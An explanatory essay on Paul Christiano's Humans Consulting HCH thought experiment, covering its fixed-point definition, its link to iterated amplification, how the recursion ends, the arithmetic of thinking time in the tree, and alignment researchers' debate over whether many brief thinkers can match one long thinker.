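# Humans Consulting HCH: a tree of people who each think briefly, compared with one person thinking for a long time

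## What Humans Consulting HCH is

Humans Consulting HCH (HCH) is a thought experiment about how much thinking a person could do with the help of copies of himself. The person has a short time to answer a question. While he works, he can ask questions of copies of himself, who each have the same short time and can consult further copies. There is no limit on the number of copies. Paul Christiano, a researcher in AI alignment (the field that tries to make AI systems do what people want), introduced HCH in January 2016. People have argued since then about whether the copies, each thinking briefly, could together work out what one person would work out by thinking for centuries.

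*Humans Consulting HCH* (Christiano 2018, a repost of the 2016 text) imagines a man called Hugh who has a question-answering machine that imitates him perfectly. The machine answers any question Q just as Hugh would answer Q if he had the machine. In effect, Hugh can consult a copy of himself, who can consult another copy, and so on without end. HCH is the name of the whole process. Christiano credits the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky with the idea of using a recursive acronym, one whose last letter stands for the acronym itself.

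If Hugh asks several questions, and each copy asks several more, the copies form a tree. Each node is one person, who receives one question, thinks for at most a fixed time t, can consult as many copies as he likes, and returns one answer. Alex Zhu (2018) describes an infinite tree of humans in boxes who pass questions down and get answers back instantly, in *Paul’s research agenda FAQ*, a guide that Christiano endorsed as a reasonable account of his views.

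The version just described is called weak HCH, and it is what most people mean by HCH. In it, a node can only send a question down the tree and receive an answer. In strong HCH, nodes can also hold longer conversations with the same copy, refer others to that copy and, according to Zhu, read and write a shared memory. Zhu also says that Christiano came to use "HCH" to mean the strong version.

### Considered judgment

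Christiano described the idea before it was called HCH, in the essay *Implementing our considered judgment*, which is on Arbital. He tried to define the "right" answer to a question precisely enough that someone could build a machine around it. He noted that the answer to one question depends on the answers to many others. The length of a flight, for example, depends on the weather and on the competence of the crew, which depends on the competence of each member, and so on. Ideally, one would have the right answers to all the related questions first. So he defined his considered judgment about a question as whatever he would write down after spending a few days on it, with all the normal tools (reasoning, programming, experiments, conversation) and an oracle that immediately returns his considered judgment about any question he gives it.

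This is circular, and the essay turns the circle into an equation. Questions and answers are computer files of at most one gigabyte. Let J be any function that takes a question and returns an answer, and let R(Q, J) be what Christiano would answer to Q after his few days if he could call J as often as he liked. His answers should be at least as good as J's, since he can look up what J returns and improve on it. J reflects his considered judgment when

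J(Q) = R(Q, J) for every question Q,

that is, when a few more days of thought, with J at hand, would change none of J's answers. A mathematician would call such a J a fixed point. Christiano also uses the philosophers' term, reflective equilibrium.

If J may answer at random, Brouwer's fixed point theorem guarantees that the equation has at least one solution. Without randomness, there may be no solution. Suppose Christiano answered some yes-or-no question by asking the oracle the same question and writing down the opposite. No definite answer would satisfy the equation, but a J that returns "yes" half the time and "no" half the time would.

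HCH keeps the circular definition but drops most of the rest. Hugh's machine replaces the oracle, and instead of requiring that J equal R, HCH requires that the machine imitate Hugh when he has access to that same machine.

### What researchers wanted it for

Alignment researchers would like an AI system to follow a person's enlightened judgment, meaning what he would conclude after as much good reflection as the question needs. Nobody can observe that judgment, and nobody knew how to specify it, so they wanted HCH as a stand-in. HCH has an exact definition that relies only on a person who answers a question in a short sitting. Christiano thought it the best precise specification available, though hardly a good one. In Arbital's version of *Humans consulting HCH*, he calls it "a pretty problematic model" without many rivals. HCH is also the ideal that iterated amplification, a training method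 of Christiano's, approximates, so researchers can study HCH to learn what that method would produce if it worked perfectly.

*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) describes how the method works. A human expert answers questions with the help of several copies of the current model. The expert picks a subquestion, a copy of the model answers it, and after several such rounds the expert composes an answer to the original question. The model is then trained to predict this team's answers. At first the model's replies are random and don't help the expert, so it learns to answer only the simple questions that the expert can answer unaided. The team can then handle slightly harder questions by breaking them into simple ones, and the model learns to match the team. The cycle repeats, with the team always slightly more capable than the model.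 If all goes well, the final model approximates the behaviour of an exponentially large team of copies of the expert.

In *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, Hubinger (2020) connects this method to HCH for the version in which the model simply imitates the team. In the limit, the process arrives at a model that further amplification does not change, and this fixed point is HCH. Reaching it would take infinite training data, an infinitely large model and infinite training time. Hubinger concludes that the two big questions about the method, whether its target is safe and whether it is capable enough to be useful, are largely questions about HCH. However, the trained model need not contain anything like a tree. Christiano and colleagues expect training to discard the division into subquestions, and the model may learn to solve a problem whole that the expert had to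 break up.

HCH therefore appears in several kinds of argument. Some people treat it as a philosophical abstraction and test it against intuitions about enlightened judgment, such as the intuition that this judgment should change only when new information arrives. Others treat it as an intermediate alignment scheme, more definite than an ideal but less definite than a design. They assume that HCH would be worth having and ask how closely a real system could approximate it and what that would require. One can also replace Hugh with a simple computing procedure and study the tree as a model of computation, like a Turing machine, to find out which problems it can solve. It helps to know which use is meant, because an objection or a result that matters for one may not matter for another. Nobody could assemble an infinite tree of Hughs, but this is no objection to HCH as an abstraction. Similarly,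 a proof that the tree can carry out any computation would not show that its answers are wise.

### How the recursion ends

Richard Kennaway, commenting on Christiano's post, asked how the recursion ever stops. If Hugh responds to a question by asking the machine, a perfect copy of Hugh will do the same, and so will the copy below that one. If Hugh responds without asking, the machine goes unused. Kennaway also asked how a copy far down who finally answers alone would differ from the copy just above him, who did not.

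Another commenter, Vaniver, agreed that some strategies fail. If Hugh only passes on the question he received, he creates an infinite tower in which nobody does any work. But Hugh can answer every question he is able to and divide the others into parts. Suppose he has to prove a conjecture. He does not know how, but he sees that he could do it if he had three lemmas (smaller results that the proof would rest on), A, B and C, so he sends each to a separate copy of himself. The copy with lemma A is stuck too, but he could settle it if he had Aa, Ab and Ac, so he sends those down. The copy who receives Aa is able to prove it and returns the proof. When the results for Ab and Ac have also come back, whether as proofs, disproofs or reports of failure, the copy above can settle A or send out further questions about it. In the end Hugh has his lemmas and proves the conjecture.

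This also disposes of Kennaway's puzzle about the last copy. He is no different from Hugh. He has an easier question.

As precautions, Vaniver suggested that Hugh attach to each subquestion a count of how often he has already divided the problem, or the whole chain of questions that led to it, so that a copy can notice when A depends on B, B on C, and C on A again. A copy who gets nowhere can say so. The scheme is still wasteful because messages travel mostly up and down the tree, so copies in different branches might prove the same useful lemma thousands of times.

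Kennaway then stated the condition generally: Hugh must use the machine only for questions that are smaller than his own in some well-ordered sense, so that no chain of ever smaller questions can go on forever. Chess is a clear example, which Christiano had used in the essay on considered judgment. To find out whether White, who is to move, can force a win, Hugh lists White's moves and asks the same question about the position after each one. If White can force a win from any of those positions, White can force a win from the current one. A copy who is given a checkmate reports the result. Induction from the final positions shows that every answer in the tree is correct, although no copy looks more than one move ahead. Only draws need care, since the players can return to an earlier position and so repeat a question. Christiano concedes that most questions can't be broken down this neatly.

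### When the questions never bottom out

If every chain of questions ends, the answers at the bottom determine the answers above them, so there is only one HCH for a given Hugh. Otherwise there may be many. For example, suppose the Hugh who forwards his question unchanged also repeats whatever answer comes back. The definition requires the machine's answer to match Hugh's, but Hugh's answer is a copy of the machine's, so any answer meets the requirement.

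A commenter called cousin_it raised a worse possibility under Christiano's post. One solution to HCH's definition might be a "universal answer", a text that brainwashes whoever reads it into returning the same text. Every copy would receive this text from the copies it consulted and return it, exactly as the definition requires. Or HCH might be irrationally convinced of something, say that God exists, and also believe that nobody can communicate the proof. Any real system would only approximate HCH, so cousin_it asked whether the approximation would find the right solution. Christiano agreed that when questions are not "well-founded", meaning that some chains of questions never end, there is a class of solutions, and somebody has to rule out any bad ones. He would not count on a method "magically finding the answer".

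He had discussed the problem in the earlier essay, where the universal answer appears as a virus V. He thought the extreme case was unlikely, because he could answer some questions directly and probably wouldn't answer those with V, and because it isn't clear that any text has such power over a reader. He worried more about milder versions, in which a harmful answer spreads through a network of related questions without ever copying itself perfectly.

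Forbidding circular questions altogether would rule out a useful technique. Suppose Hugh has searched for the best plan to reach the moon and has a candidate. He can ask the machine the same question he is supposed to be answering, and switch to its plan if that is better. As long as he has some chance of coming up with the best plan himself, that plan ends up as the fixed point. Christiano describes this trick and calls it dangerous. The plan that survives is the one that looks best to Hugh, and it may look good to him only because it is persuasive.

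Christiano hoped that scrutiny would keep errors under control. With so many copies available, Hugh can run each check several times in different ways, and before he reads an answer he can ask whether reading it would lead him into a mistake. Christiano compared this to computing with unreliable parts, where error correction works only if it removes errors faster than it introduces them. His intuition was that careful people would meet that condition, but he offered no proof. If they would not, he wanted attention to go to well-founded questions.

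### A definition, not a machine

In a later comment under the same post, Rafael Harth pointed out that HCH is a family of schemes, which he writes as HCH(h, t), where h is the person and t is the time each copy has to think. Both matter. Christiano had written in the earlier essay that a four-year-old who thought carefully about political economy would probably do no better than his knee-jerk reaction, because he would not know to ask how to approach the question. An adult with only a few seconds would also do badly, because he would have no time to take in the answers he got back. Later versions give each copy less time than Christiano's few days. Harth's example uses an hour, and *A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification*, from Ought, a research organisation that ran experiments with divided work, allows fifteen minutes.

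Time freezes for each copy of Hugh while he waits for an answer from the tree below him, so his clock runs only while he is thinking. Without this rule HCH would be pointless, since, as Ought notes, everyone below the top node would have to finish within the top node's own fifteen minutes. An experimenter can't freeze a real person, and stopping the clock while a worker waits gives the worker extra time to think. Ought prefers to bring in a new worker after each consultation, who continues from the previous worker's notes. Anything the previous worker did not write down is lost.

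Harth says nobody could ever implement HCH, because it requires the freezing and infinitely many copies of the same person. People can only build approximations, and Christiano defined several along with HCH itself. In the simplest, HCHᴾ, a prediction algorithm P predicts what a person would say after consulting P's own predictions. If P predicted HCH instead, it would have to guess the output of the entire infinite tree. HCHᴾ is easier to implement but will generally predict less well. A second variant uses a learning algorithm that looks for the output a person would rate most highly after consulting that same algorithm, and a third uses the prices in a prediction market. None of them can be more capable than the predictor, learner or market inside it. Christiano did not know whether they would be as capable, but he guessed that the learner's version probably could be and the other two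 probably could not.

Kennaway also objected that even if Hugh asks only smaller questions, the machine just gives him the answer he would have reached on his own, perhaps sooner if it runs faster than he does. That may well be true if Hugh has unlimited time, since he could work through all the subquestions himself. But if he has to stop after fifteen minutes, all the copies below him can together do vastly more thinking than he does.

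## How thinking time adds up when nobody thinks for long

How much more depends on the time limit t, the number b of questions each person asks, and the number L of levels, counting the top person as level one. The top level has one person, the next has b, the next has b², and so on down to b^(L−1) at the bottom. If everyone uses his full time, the total thinking time is

t(1 + b + b² + … + b^(L−1)) = t(b^L − 1)/(b − 1).

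The right-hand side comes from multiplying the sum in brackets by b and subtracting the original sum, which cancels everything except b^L − 1. This shortcut fails when b = 1, but then the tree is a single chain of L people and the total is tL.

In a comment on Christiano's post, cousin_it asked for the hardest problem that a tree with limited resources could solve. In the example, each person has one day and can ask ten questions, and the tree has ten levels. That makes (10^10 − 1)/9 = 1,111,111,111 people who think for a day each, or about 3 million years in total. Christiano guessed that such a tree could get roughly from no calculus to general relativity, if nodes could also refer each other to existing copies.

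The total grows quickly with the number of levels. Four levels give about three years, six give 304 years, and ten give 3 million years. These totals count the top person as a level. If cousin_it had meant ten levels below the top person, the total would be 30 million years.

Nine tenths of these people are on the bottom level. They have nobody to consult, so each of them does what Hugh could do alone in one day. The 3 million years are therefore mostly a billion separate days of unaided work. Only 111 people are on the top three levels, and they make the first decisions about how to divide the problem.

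The formula also assumes that everyone above the bottom asks all ten questions. If people asked five each, the total would fall from 3 million years to about 6,700 years, and if they asked two each, to less than three years. Christiano's HCH has no fixed number of questions or levels, so its total has no upper limit. But a particular question may need only a small tree, and when Hugh can answer at once, the total is a few minutes.

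Adding levels to the tree easily makes up for the total thinking time lost to shorter turns. A day here means eight hours of thinking, both in the tree and for the long thinker (one person who works on the question for years or centuries). Cutting each turn from a day to ten minutes divides the total by 48, but adding two levels multiplies it by 100.

Ought's *Factored Cognition*, which introduces the organisation's research on breaking thinking into small, mostly independent tasks, gives an example in which each person gets fifteen minutes to work. A person can delegate up to 100 tasks to copies of himself, so together they can do a little over 25 hours of thinking. If each copy has 100 copies to delegate to as well, the total is 316 eight-hour days. One more level brings it to 86 years, and another to about 8,600.

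### Total time, experienced time and clock time

Each participant in cousin_it's tree experiences one day, not 3 million years. This includes the person at the top, whose clock stops while he waits for an answer. Adding levels increases the total thinking time, but each person still experiences only time t.

The time someone outside the tree waits for the final answer is a separate quantity, which depends on how many questions people send at once. Suppose real people fill the tree, work at normal speed and stop thinking while they wait. If everyone sends all ten questions at once, the copies who receive them work in parallel, so each level adds only one day to the wait and the final answer is ready after ten days. If everyone waits for the answer to one question before sending the next, only one person in the whole tree is thinking at any moment, and the wait is the full 3 million years.

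Most people would probably do something in between, sending a few questions, reading the answers and sending a few more. If everyone sends his questions in r rounds, the wait is

t(r^L − 1)/(r − 1),

which is the earlier formula with rounds in place of questions. Two rounds of five questions take 1,023 days, or nearly three years. Three rounds take about 81 years. In all these cases the total thinking time is still 3 million years, and each participant still experiences one day.

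The ten-day version is fast because nobody waits for one answer before choosing his next question. This works for someone who knows from the start which three lemmas his proof needs, but not for someone who would drop lemma B on learning that lemma A is false. The ten-day version also requires a billion people working on the bottom level at the same time.

Thought experiments usually assume that the person asking a question doesn't have to wait for the answer. Ought imagines assistants so fast that their answers arrive immediately, though each still experiences fifteen minutes. An assistant who ran 900 times faster than the person at the top would finish his fifteen minutes in one second of that person's time. To answer him as quickly, his own assistants would have to run 900 times faster than he does, or 810,000 times faster than the person at the top, and so on down the tree.

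For the long thinker, all three times are the same. If he thinks for 3 million years, he experiences 3 million years, and anyone waiting for him waits that long too. It is therefore misleading to say that HCH "thinks for 3 million years" without saying which time is meant, because it suggests that someone in the tree has 3 million years of experience, and nobody does.

### What reaches the top

The top person learns about all this work only from the answers to his own questions. If each answer is 2,000 words long, he receives 20,000 words, which he can read in 80 minutes at 250 words a minute. Each answer condenses about 304,000 years of thinking, or about 152 years per word.

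Everyone else in the tree also writes an answer. These answers total about 2.2 trillion words, of which the top person reads one in 111 million. The rest can affect his conclusion only by influencing the answers he does read. A discovery on the bottom level has to pass through nine answers to reach him. At each step, someone who has read 20,000 words writes 2,000, and must choose what to keep without having seen the original problem, unless their brief described it.

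How much this matters depends on the question. If Hugh asks whether White can force a win from some chess position, he needs only a yes or no, however many people worked on the answer. The same goes for a lemma when he only needs to know whether it is true. But if he asks for the best theory of some unfamiliar subject, he has to understand the answer well enough to use it, and 2,000 words may be too few.

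Longer messages would help less than one might expect, because a person can read only so much in his turn. One of the gigabyte files in Christiano's essay on Arbital could hold roughly 170 million words of plain English. Reading it would take him almost four years at eight hours a day, and he has only a few days. He could search the file with a program or ask the oracle what was in it, but he would still have to read the results.

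Large files are more useful when the people who receive them don't have to read them. Christiano's essay describes how to carry out a long computation that fits in a gigabyte of memory. Each person advances the computation by one step and asks the oracle for the result of the rest. This is the chain with b = 1, and the whole state passes intact from person to person. The method works because each person can carry out a step by rule, without understanding what the computation is for.

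Messages going down the tree also carry limited information. Someone on the bottom level knows only what was passed on about the original problem through nine rounds of written briefs. That may be enough, since a person proving a small lemma may not need to know why anyone wants it, but without knowing why, he can't tell whether a different lemma would have been more useful.

### What each turn costs

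Each person has to spend some of his time reading the question and writing an answer. If that takes five minutes, it uses up half of a ten-minute turn but only about 1% of an eight-hour day.

In a tree of ten-minute turns, reading briefs and writing answers takes up half the time on every level, and so half of the total. With ten questions each and ten levels, the total is about 63,000 years, of which some 32,000 are overhead. Measured by the total alone, this is a small loss, because one more level multiplies the remaining thinking time by ten. But each person still has only five minutes for the question itself, however many levels there are. If a step in the reasoning takes one person six minutes, nobody in the tree can complete it without finding a way to divide it. If turns were five minutes or less, nobody would have any time to think, however many people there were.

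Consulting copies takes time too. Hugh's clock runs while he writes a question and while he reads the reply. Let o be the time for reading the brief and writing the answer, and c the time for writing one question and reading the reply. The time he has left to think is

t − o − bc.

If a person spends five minutes of a ten-minute turn on overhead and one minute on each consultation, asking five questions leaves no time to think, and asking three leaves two minutes. The time limit therefore restricts how many questions a person can ask, although the formula for the total treats the two as independent.

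If everyone has ten minutes and asks three questions, ten levels contain less than two years of thinking, compared with 63,000 years if everyone could somehow ask ten. With three questions each, the tree would need twenty levels to make up the difference. HCH allows any number of levels, but a discovery at the bottom would have to pass through nineteen answers on its way to the top, instead of nine.

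Ought's example leaves even less time per task. Someone who delegated all 100 tasks in his fifteen minutes would have nine seconds for each, including writing the task and reading the result. He could send out a prepared list and glance at one-word replies, but he couldn't read 100 paragraphs. For most questions he would therefore delegate far fewer tasks, and the totals would be much smaller.

Longer turns also allow longer answers. Reading the 20,000 words that reach the top person in cousin_it's tree would take eight full ten-minute turns. In two minutes of one such turn, he could read only 500 words, or fifty for each of ten answers. In an eight-hour day, he could read all 20,000 words in 80 minutes and type a 2,000-word answer in 50 more, at 40 words a minute. Those 130 minutes are more than a quarter of his day. The 1% figure holds only when the brief and the answer are short and he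 has little else to read.

The reason to prefer short turns comes from machine learning, though it would otherwise seem best to give everyone at least a day. Ought wants to record how people deliberate and train a model to imitate them. The only concrete way it knows to do this is to have people take explicit actions in narrow contexts, which means cutting deliberation into many small tasks.

### The tree and the long thinker compared

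The fairest comparison gives the long thinker the same total thinking time as the tree, which is 3 million years with cousin_it's numbers. Using six levels instead of ten reduces the total to about three centuries and changes only the scale of the comparison below. That comparison uses weak HCH, the basic version.

| | The tree (one day, ten questions, ten levels) | The long thinker |
|---|---|---|
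| Memory | Everyone starts with what Hugh knew at the outset, plus a brief. After his day, only his written answer remains. | He keeps his notes and whatever he remembers, though he will forget a great deal. |
| Order of steps | Many people can work at once. Each can follow up an answer only while he has questions and time left. | He takes one step after another, and any step can depend on all the earlier ones. |
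| Skills acquired | Nobody gets more than a day's practice. He can pass on advice, but not the skill. | He can practise for years and use the skill from then on. |
| Who sees the whole problem | The top person sees the original question and ten summaries. The others see the questions they receive and the answers to their own. | One person sees the question and all the work, though never all at once. |
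| Repeated work | People in different branches may prove the same lemma without knowing it. | He proves it once and looks it up in his notes. |
| Cost of a change of mind | The person needs another question and time to ask it. All the work under the abandoned question may go to waste. | He loses the time since he went wrong, but keeps what he learned from it. |

Much of the dispute over HCH is about whether the tree can do without long-practised skills and a view of the whole problem. The effects of repeated work and changes of mind are easier to estimate.

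If a thousand people in different branches each spend a day on the same lemma, the waste is trivial in a tree of a billion people. A harder lemma might need six levels of its own, or 304 years of thinking. A thousand separate proofs would take 304,000 years, a tenth of the whole tree, while the long thinker would prove it once in 304 years. The tree therefore contains less distinct thinking than its total thinking time suggests, though the repetition doesn't make the final answer worse.

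Asking exactly the same question twice may add nothing, because two perfect copies of Hugh who receive the same brief under the same conditions will think the same thoughts and make the same mistakes. To get a real second opinion, he has to ask differently, for example by asking one copy to find a proof and another to find a counterexample. This uses one more of his ten questions and gives him another answer to read.

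The top person loses little of his own time when he changes his mind. Suppose he realises after seven questions that he has been asking about the wrong thing. The people below him have done 2.1 million years of thinking, but he has lost only the part of his day that he used for those questions and their answers, and he has three questions left with which to start again. A long thinker who notices the same mistake after 2.1 million years has lived through all of them, but he still has 900,000 years left and can change his mind as often as he likes.

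Correcting a mistake is harder for someone in the middle of the tree. If a person on level five discovers that his question rests on a false assumption, he can say so in his answer. The person above him can then ask a better question if he has one left, but it goes to a new copy, who knows only what the brief includes about the first attempt. If the mistake comes from how the top person divided the problem, the warning has to be passed up through four answers before it reaches the only person who can divide it differently.

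## The case that many short thinkers can match one long thinker

In 2021 Ajeya Cotra, of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, proposed that alignment researchers practise on AI models that already know more about a subject than some people do. In one exercise, people who know little about the subject would try to train a model as well as experts could. Cotra listed several things that might help them, including splitting the problem among many people, as in HCH.

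John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, doubted that this exercise could succeed without major new ideas. He wrote in a comment that a business owner who hires a lawyer usually ends up with a worse contract than an owner who knows the law himself, and that people have had centuries to fix this. Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, replied that the owner might do as well as the expert after a year of studying the relevant law, and that iterated amplification offered some hope of achieving this. Wentworth objected that the method adds more people rather than giving one person more time. Shah admitted that he had spoken loosely, but he had the same hope for a team of 2^100 copies of the owner. He found it easier to ask first what a person gains from long thought, then whether HCH gets the same benefits, and then whether iterated amplification gets the same benefits as HCH.

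Wentworth asked where anyone had got the idea that HCH brings the benefits of long thought, since he saw no reason to expect "anything remotely similar". Cotra answered with an example about buying a house. Raemon, a commenter, thought the hope was that a great many short thinkers would divide up their goals well enough to match one person thinking for a long time, and thought Ought was founded to test this. Christiano replied that this was what he had in mind, and that nobody knew whether it would work. Adam Shimi, an alignment researcher, traced the idea to Christiano's early posts. Shah didn't really know where he had got it, but guessed that it came from long comment threads.

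### Four claims of different strength

These people did not all defend the same claim. Shimi pointed to the post in which Christiano offers HCH as the best available specification of a person's enlightened judgment. If that is a definition, HCH can't fall short of long thought, because it defines the term. Christiano leaned this way in his reply to Raemon, saying that it isn't clear what "a human thinking 10,000 years" means and that HCH is one way to make the phrase definite. But people already have some idea of what long reflection should produce, and a definition that conflicts with that idea is a bad one. Shimi compared HCH with coherent extrapolated volition, Yudkowsky's proposal that an AI should do what people would want if they knew more and had thought longer. That proposal states the desired property directly. HCH is more concrete, but its supporters have to argue that it has the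 property.

In *Paul's research agenda FAQ*, Zhu makes the bolder claim that even weak HCH can imitate one person thinking for a long time. If so, the tree can do anything that person can do, because its members can simulate the person's days one at a time.

Cotra and Christiano hoped that HCH would give the same benefits as one person thinking for a long time. The tree would not have to imitate that person, since it might reach equally good answers in a quite different way. When someone reminded Cotra that nobody in HCH thinks for long, she said she knew this, but was used to treating HCH as a stand-in for anything that delivers the benefits of long thought. She added that it might not work out.

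Shah said the safety argument needs only a much weaker claim, that a large team of copies of a non-expert could be as capable as an expert. He treated the imitation claim as mostly an "intuition pump", a story that makes a conclusion feel plausible without proving it. Wentworth thought this version made more sense. He complained that talking about one person thinking for a long time suggests a structural similarity that doesn't exist, and Shah agreed.

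Shah's version also allows enormous waste. The business owner needs perhaps a year to learn the law, so a team of 2^100 people, a number with 31 digits, could spend nearly all its effort on dead ends and still match him. Zhu's practical aims are modest. He compares the help that Christiano's proposed assistants might give with what 1,000 competent people could do in ten years, and he does not expect the assistants to make centuries' worth of philosophical progress on their own.

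An objection can rule out exact imitation of a long thinker without ruling out equally good answers. For example, if no written notes can preserve a practised skill, the tree can't imitate a long thinker exactly, but it might still judge a contract as well as a lawyer does.

### A search for a house

Cotra's example is deciding where to buy a house. She would consider hundreds of cities, each with dozens of neighbourhoods, and judge each neighbourhood on dozens of features, such as safety, walkability and price per square foot. With enough time she would check them all herself, or she could have many clones each check a single feature of a single neighbourhood. Other clones would combine the reports to judge each neighbourhood overall, and a knockout tournament would then find the best.

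Suppose there are 300 cities with 30 neighbourhoods each, and 30 features to check in each of the 9,000 neighbourhoods. That makes 270,000 checks. Each neighbourhood also needs an overall judgment, which adds 9,000 jobs. The knockout takes 8,999 comparisons, since each one eliminates one neighbourhood. If every job takes an hour, the search takes 287,999 hours, or about 99 years for one person working eight hours a day.

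In the tree, the top person splits the list of neighbourhoods in half, asks a different copy for the best neighbourhood in each half, and compares the two winners. Those copies do the same with their halves. After at most fourteen rounds of halving, each list contains one neighbourhood, and the copy who receives it asks thirty others about its features. The tree has 16 levels, so if everyone on a level works at the same time, the answer is ready after 16 hours, and nobody has worked for more than one hour. The tree may even choose better than the long thinker, because the first house prices he collected are almost a century out of date by the time he finishes.

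Small errors add up over the rounds of a knockout. If whoever compares the best neighbourhood with a rival wrongly prefers the rival one time in twenty, the best neighbourhood has only about an even chance of surviving all thirteen or fourteen of its comparisons. A rival that wins by mistake is usually nearly as good, so this matters less than it seems to. For an important choice, people in the tree could also repeat each comparison with differently worded questions.

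This case is easy for the tree because Cotra knows what she wants to check before the search begins, the result of one check hardly affects another, and each result fits in a few words. Someone judging a neighbourhood can read thirty 100-word reports in 12 minutes. If Cotra had to visit several hundred neighbourhoods to find out what she cared about, she could not write the list of features in advance.

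Wentworth replied that Cotra was assuming that problems factor, meaning that they break into parts that people can work on separately. Cotra agreed, but said that for alignment, the question that has to factor is how good the AI's proposed action is. This requires less than dividing up every kind of thinking. Judging a finished contract is probably easier to divide than writing one, since each copy can take one clause and look for ways it might go wrong. But somebody still has to know what to look for, and if no copy of the business owner has heard of a certain tax, nobody will check how the contract affects it.

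### Passing the work on

Zhu also has an argument for problems that have no ready list of checks. A person can make some progress on a question, share what he has with another copy of himself, and ask that copy to make more. In this relay, the copies divide up the time, but each works on the whole problem.

In weak HCH, Hugh would spend a day on the question, write notes, and send both the question and the notes to a copy with instructions to continue. The copy would work for a day, add to the notes and send everything to another copy. Whoever solves the problem writes the answer, and everyone above him returns it unchanged. With one-day turns, a century of work takes 36,500 people. The notes should include a count of the turns, so that the relay ends even if nobody solves the problem.

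Zhu then moves from one person to a team. Members of a team talk to each other, which nodes in weak HCH can't do directly, but a secretary can relay their messages. Each morning, the secretary has every member's notes and the messages they wrote the day before. He asks a separate copy to do each member's work for the day, then collects the new notes and messages and passes everything to the next secretary. A team of ten, working every day for ten years, takes 40,150 people, including a new secretary each day. Zhu repeats the step to get teams of teams, which make up a corporation, and then many corporations dealing with each other. He concludes that weak HCH could do the mental work of an economy as large as that of the United States.

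At that size, the secretary's bundle has little room for each worker's notes. If a message can hold at most a gigabyte, as in Christiano's essay on considered judgment, and the economy has 100 million workers, each worker's notes can be only about ten characters long. The tree can avoid the bundle by reconstructing notes when someone needs them. To find out what a worker wrote on Tuesday, a node asks copies to repeat the work from Monday's notes, which other copies have to reconstruct from Sunday's, and so on back to the first day. If each day's notes depend on just two records from the day before, the number of people needed doubles with every day. After a year, that number has 110 digits. HCH allows this as an abstraction, but no real system could do it.

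Every worker in this economy is also Hugh. Real economies depend on people who have spent years learning different trades, but Hugh would have to learn each trade from notes.

The relay therefore depends on the notes. They must contain everything from earlier days that would change what Hugh does today, including the results so far, the approaches that failed and why, his untested hunches, and the meaning of any terms he has invented. They must also be short enough for him to absorb. If he spends half of an eight-hour day reading at 250 words a minute, he gets through 60,000 words, about the length of a short novel. This limit stays the same however long the relay runs. An archive can hold more, and Hugh can ask copies to search it, but he has to know what to ask for.

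When each step follows a rule, the notes can hold everything that matters, so the imitation is exact. For other kinds of work, Zhu assumes that a person can write down most of what they gained from a day's thinking. People have run real relays to test how far this is true.

### Fermat's last theorem in two billion years

Even if the people in the tree relay their thinking perfectly, the tree can achieve only what one long thinker could, so the case also depends on how much a long thinker can achieve. Zhu argues that every difficult insight comes from a chain of smaller, easier ones. He concludes that a "universal reasoner", a person who can carry out any step-by-step procedure by reflection, should be able to reach arbitrarily complex insights by reflecting for long enough.

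Zhu's example is Fermat's last theorem, which says that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solution in positive whole numbers when n is greater than 2. Mathematicians took more than 350 years to prove it. He asks whether someone with an IQ of 120 who knows only arithmetic could do it alone, and argues from four premises:

- Someone with an IQ of 180 who knows only arithmetic could prove the theorem in 2,000 years.
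- Someone with an IQ of 160 could make as much progress in 100 years as someone with an IQ of 180 makes in one.
- The same holds for an IQ of 140 compared with 160.
- The same holds for an IQ of 120 compared with 140.

The person with an IQ of 120 would then need 2,000 × 100 × 100 × 100 years, or 2 billion years. Zhu thinks the conclusion sounds absurd mainly because people have poor intuitions about what anyone could do in that much time.

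He supports the figure of 2,000 years by pointing out that people with IQs below 180 made most of the progress in mathematics. But they did it together, and a thousand mathematicians working for ten years put in 10,000 years of work, so 2,000 may be far too low for one person. A higher figure would not hurt the argument much, because the tree has no size limit. If the true figure is 20,000, the total rises from 2 billion to 20 billion years.

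The rate of 100 years for one matters much more, because Zhu multiplies by it three times. With a rate of ten, the total would be 2 million years, and with a rate of 1,000, it would be 2 trillion. He gives no evidence for any particular rate. By using a rate at all, he also assumes that the less able person is only slower. If one of the 2,000 years contains an idea that the person with an IQ of 160 would never have and could not follow if they read it, no amount of extra time would let them reproduce that year's work.

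The same reasoning can be extended to lower IQs. Three more steps at the same rate would imply that someone with an IQ of 60 could prove the theorem in 2 quadrillion years, and the argument includes no stopping point. Zhu reports that Christiano thinks most humans above some threshold of intelligence are universal reasoners but chimpanzees are not. If so, the extrapolation fails below that threshold, and the argument needs a separate reason to think that an IQ of 120 is high enough.

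Without the ladder, a person could eventually find a proof by blind search, but two billion years would be nowhere near enough time. He would write out every possible string of symbols and check whether each is a valid proof, which requires only the ability to follow rules exactly. But an alphabet of 100 symbols gives 10^100 strings of just 50 symbols, and a complete formal proof of Fermat's last theorem would be vastly longer. Zhu's rates are supposed to show that a person does far better than blind search.

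His argument is also about a single person who lives for 2 billion years and keeps what he learns. A tree in which everyone asks ten questions and works for a day needs only 13 levels to contain about 3 billion years of thinking. But nearly all of that thinking happens in parallel, and a long proof has steps that depend on earlier steps. A relay preserves the order, but it needs 730 billion people, each of whom starts his day knowing only arithmetic. The last of them has one day to read the notes, understand enough modern mathematics to continue, and add the next step.

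Zhu sketches how copies might divide the work on a hard mathematical problem. One part is to think of possible approaches, and another is to try each approach and start again with the new problem it leads to. The first part can be divided further, with a copy looking at one feature of the problem and asking whether he has solved anything similar. This is reasonable advice, but a good mathematician would answer that question by drawing on years of experience solving problems, which Hugh's copies don't have.

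### From no calculus to general relativity

Christiano guessed that cousin_it's ten-level tree could get roughly from no calculus to general relativity, which is the boldest estimate of what a tree of limited size could do. He assumed that nodes could use pointers, which are references to existing copies. He also said that the answer depends on the person and is hard to know, and that most people are less optimistic.

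The tree's total thinking time, about 3 million years, is not obviously too small. Newton and Leibniz developed calculus in the late seventeenth century, and Einstein completed general relativity in 1915, about 250 years later. If 10,000 people had worked on mathematics and physics throughout that period, they would have put in 2.5 million years.

However, those people had years to learn their subjects. Cousin_it replied that one day isn't enough even to become fluent in calculus. Cousin_it also asked Christiano how people on different levels of the tree would typically spend their day, but the thread contains no answer.

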